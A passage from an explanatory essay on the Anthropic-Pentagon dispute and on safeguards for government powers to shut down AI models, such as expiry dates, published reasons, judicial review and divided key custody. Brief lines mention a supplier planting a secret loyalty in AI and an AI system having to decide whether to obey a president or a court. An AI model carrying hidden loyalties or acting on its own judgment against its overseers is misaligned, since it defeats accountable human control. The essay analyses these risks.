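On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from military contracts under one law, but the California ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

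The government has a reasonable argument about who should decide how an army fights. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argues that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war and that a supplier should not have a veto. A company that could disable an army would also be dangerous. But as Lin pointed out, the Pentagon could have bought its AI elsewhere without trying to stop other agencies and contractors from dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

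The case shows an elected government punishing a company that refused to remove limits on two uses of AI that would help a would-be dictator, though nothing in Lin's order shows that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance or a coup. An American court quickly stopped much of the punishment, and a Chinese company would have had little hope of that. But Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the government could probably get what it wanted elsewhere, whoever won in court. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy critical AI from several independent suppliers, which makes it harder for one company to plant a secret loyalty but also makes it easier for a government to find a supplier that will not refuse.

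### Fast powers that are harder to abuse

A government can keep the power to act quickly while making that power harder to misuse. The main safeguards barely delay the first order, but each can fail.

| Safeguard | What it does | Delay before acting | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Ends an order that nobody renews | None | The same official keeps renewing it |
| Published reasons | Lets outsiders test the government's claims | Hours at most | Officials invent reasons later or keep them secret |
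| Judicial review | Lets an independent body cancel the order | None, if review comes afterwards | Judges defer to the executive or rule too late |
| Divided custody | Stops one person from acting alone | Minutes to hours | One leader controls several key holders |

Expiry dates matter because the risk of abuse accumulates. If officials have a 1% chance of seriously abusing a power each year, the chance is about 10% over a decade and 39% over fifty years. But an expiry date offers little protection if the officials who hold the power, or their supporters, decide on renewal. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, had a four-year limit, and a parliament of his supporters renewed it. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary who suspended a model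 would also decide whether to extend the suspension. Requiring Congress to vote on the extension would be a stronger check. South Korea's constitution goes further by requiring the president to end martial law whenever a majority of legislators demands it.

The Pentagon case shows why written reasons are useful. One of the two laws required Hegseth to explain in writing why less intrusive measures would not work and to notify Congress. He notified Congress, but neither his letters nor the rest of the record described any alternatives the Pentagon had considered. The only real justification was a four-page memorandum, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The requirement did not prevent the designation, but it gave Lin something to check. For an AI shutdown, officials could publish their main reasons and show any details that might help an attacker only to a judge.

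Courts can review an order after it takes effect. In an emergency, the US attorney general can authorize surveillance of a suspected foreign agent at once, but the government must apply to a special court within seven days. That court normally hears only the government's side and approves most applications, so a court for AI shutdowns should also hear the developer. But a deadline for review would not stop judges from deferring to the government. The two courts in the Anthropic dispute considered much the same conduct and disagreed about whether it was retaliation.

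Dividing a shutdown power among several key holders could prevent some abuse. Suppose each key holder has a 90% chance of approving a necessary shutdown and a 10% chance of approving an abusive one. If any two of three independent key holders can order a shutdown, the necessary one has a 97% chance of going ahead and the abusive one a 3% chance. Requiring all three would cut the chance of abuse to 0.1%, but the necessary shutdown would go ahead only 73% of the time. These figures hold only if the key holders decide independently, so a president should not be able to appoint and dismiss two of the three.

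ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, already protects an important cryptographic key in a similar way. At each of two sites, staff can use the key only if at least three of seven outside volunteers take part. These volunteers meet by appointment, but the people in charge of an AI shutdown would need to respond at any hour.

The key holders should also be able to shut down the government's own systems. If their authority covered only private companies, every shutdown would increase the state's advantage over everyone else.

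All these safeguards work only if someone obeys the court or the legislature when the executive does not want to. In South Korea the soldiers' reluctance helped, but an AI system might carry out an illegal order without hesitation. Developers could train military systems to refuse to take part in a coup, whoever gives the order. Even a contract for "all lawful uses" would allow such refusals, since a coup is illegal. But if a president and a court disagreed about what the law allowed, the system would have to decide whom to believe.
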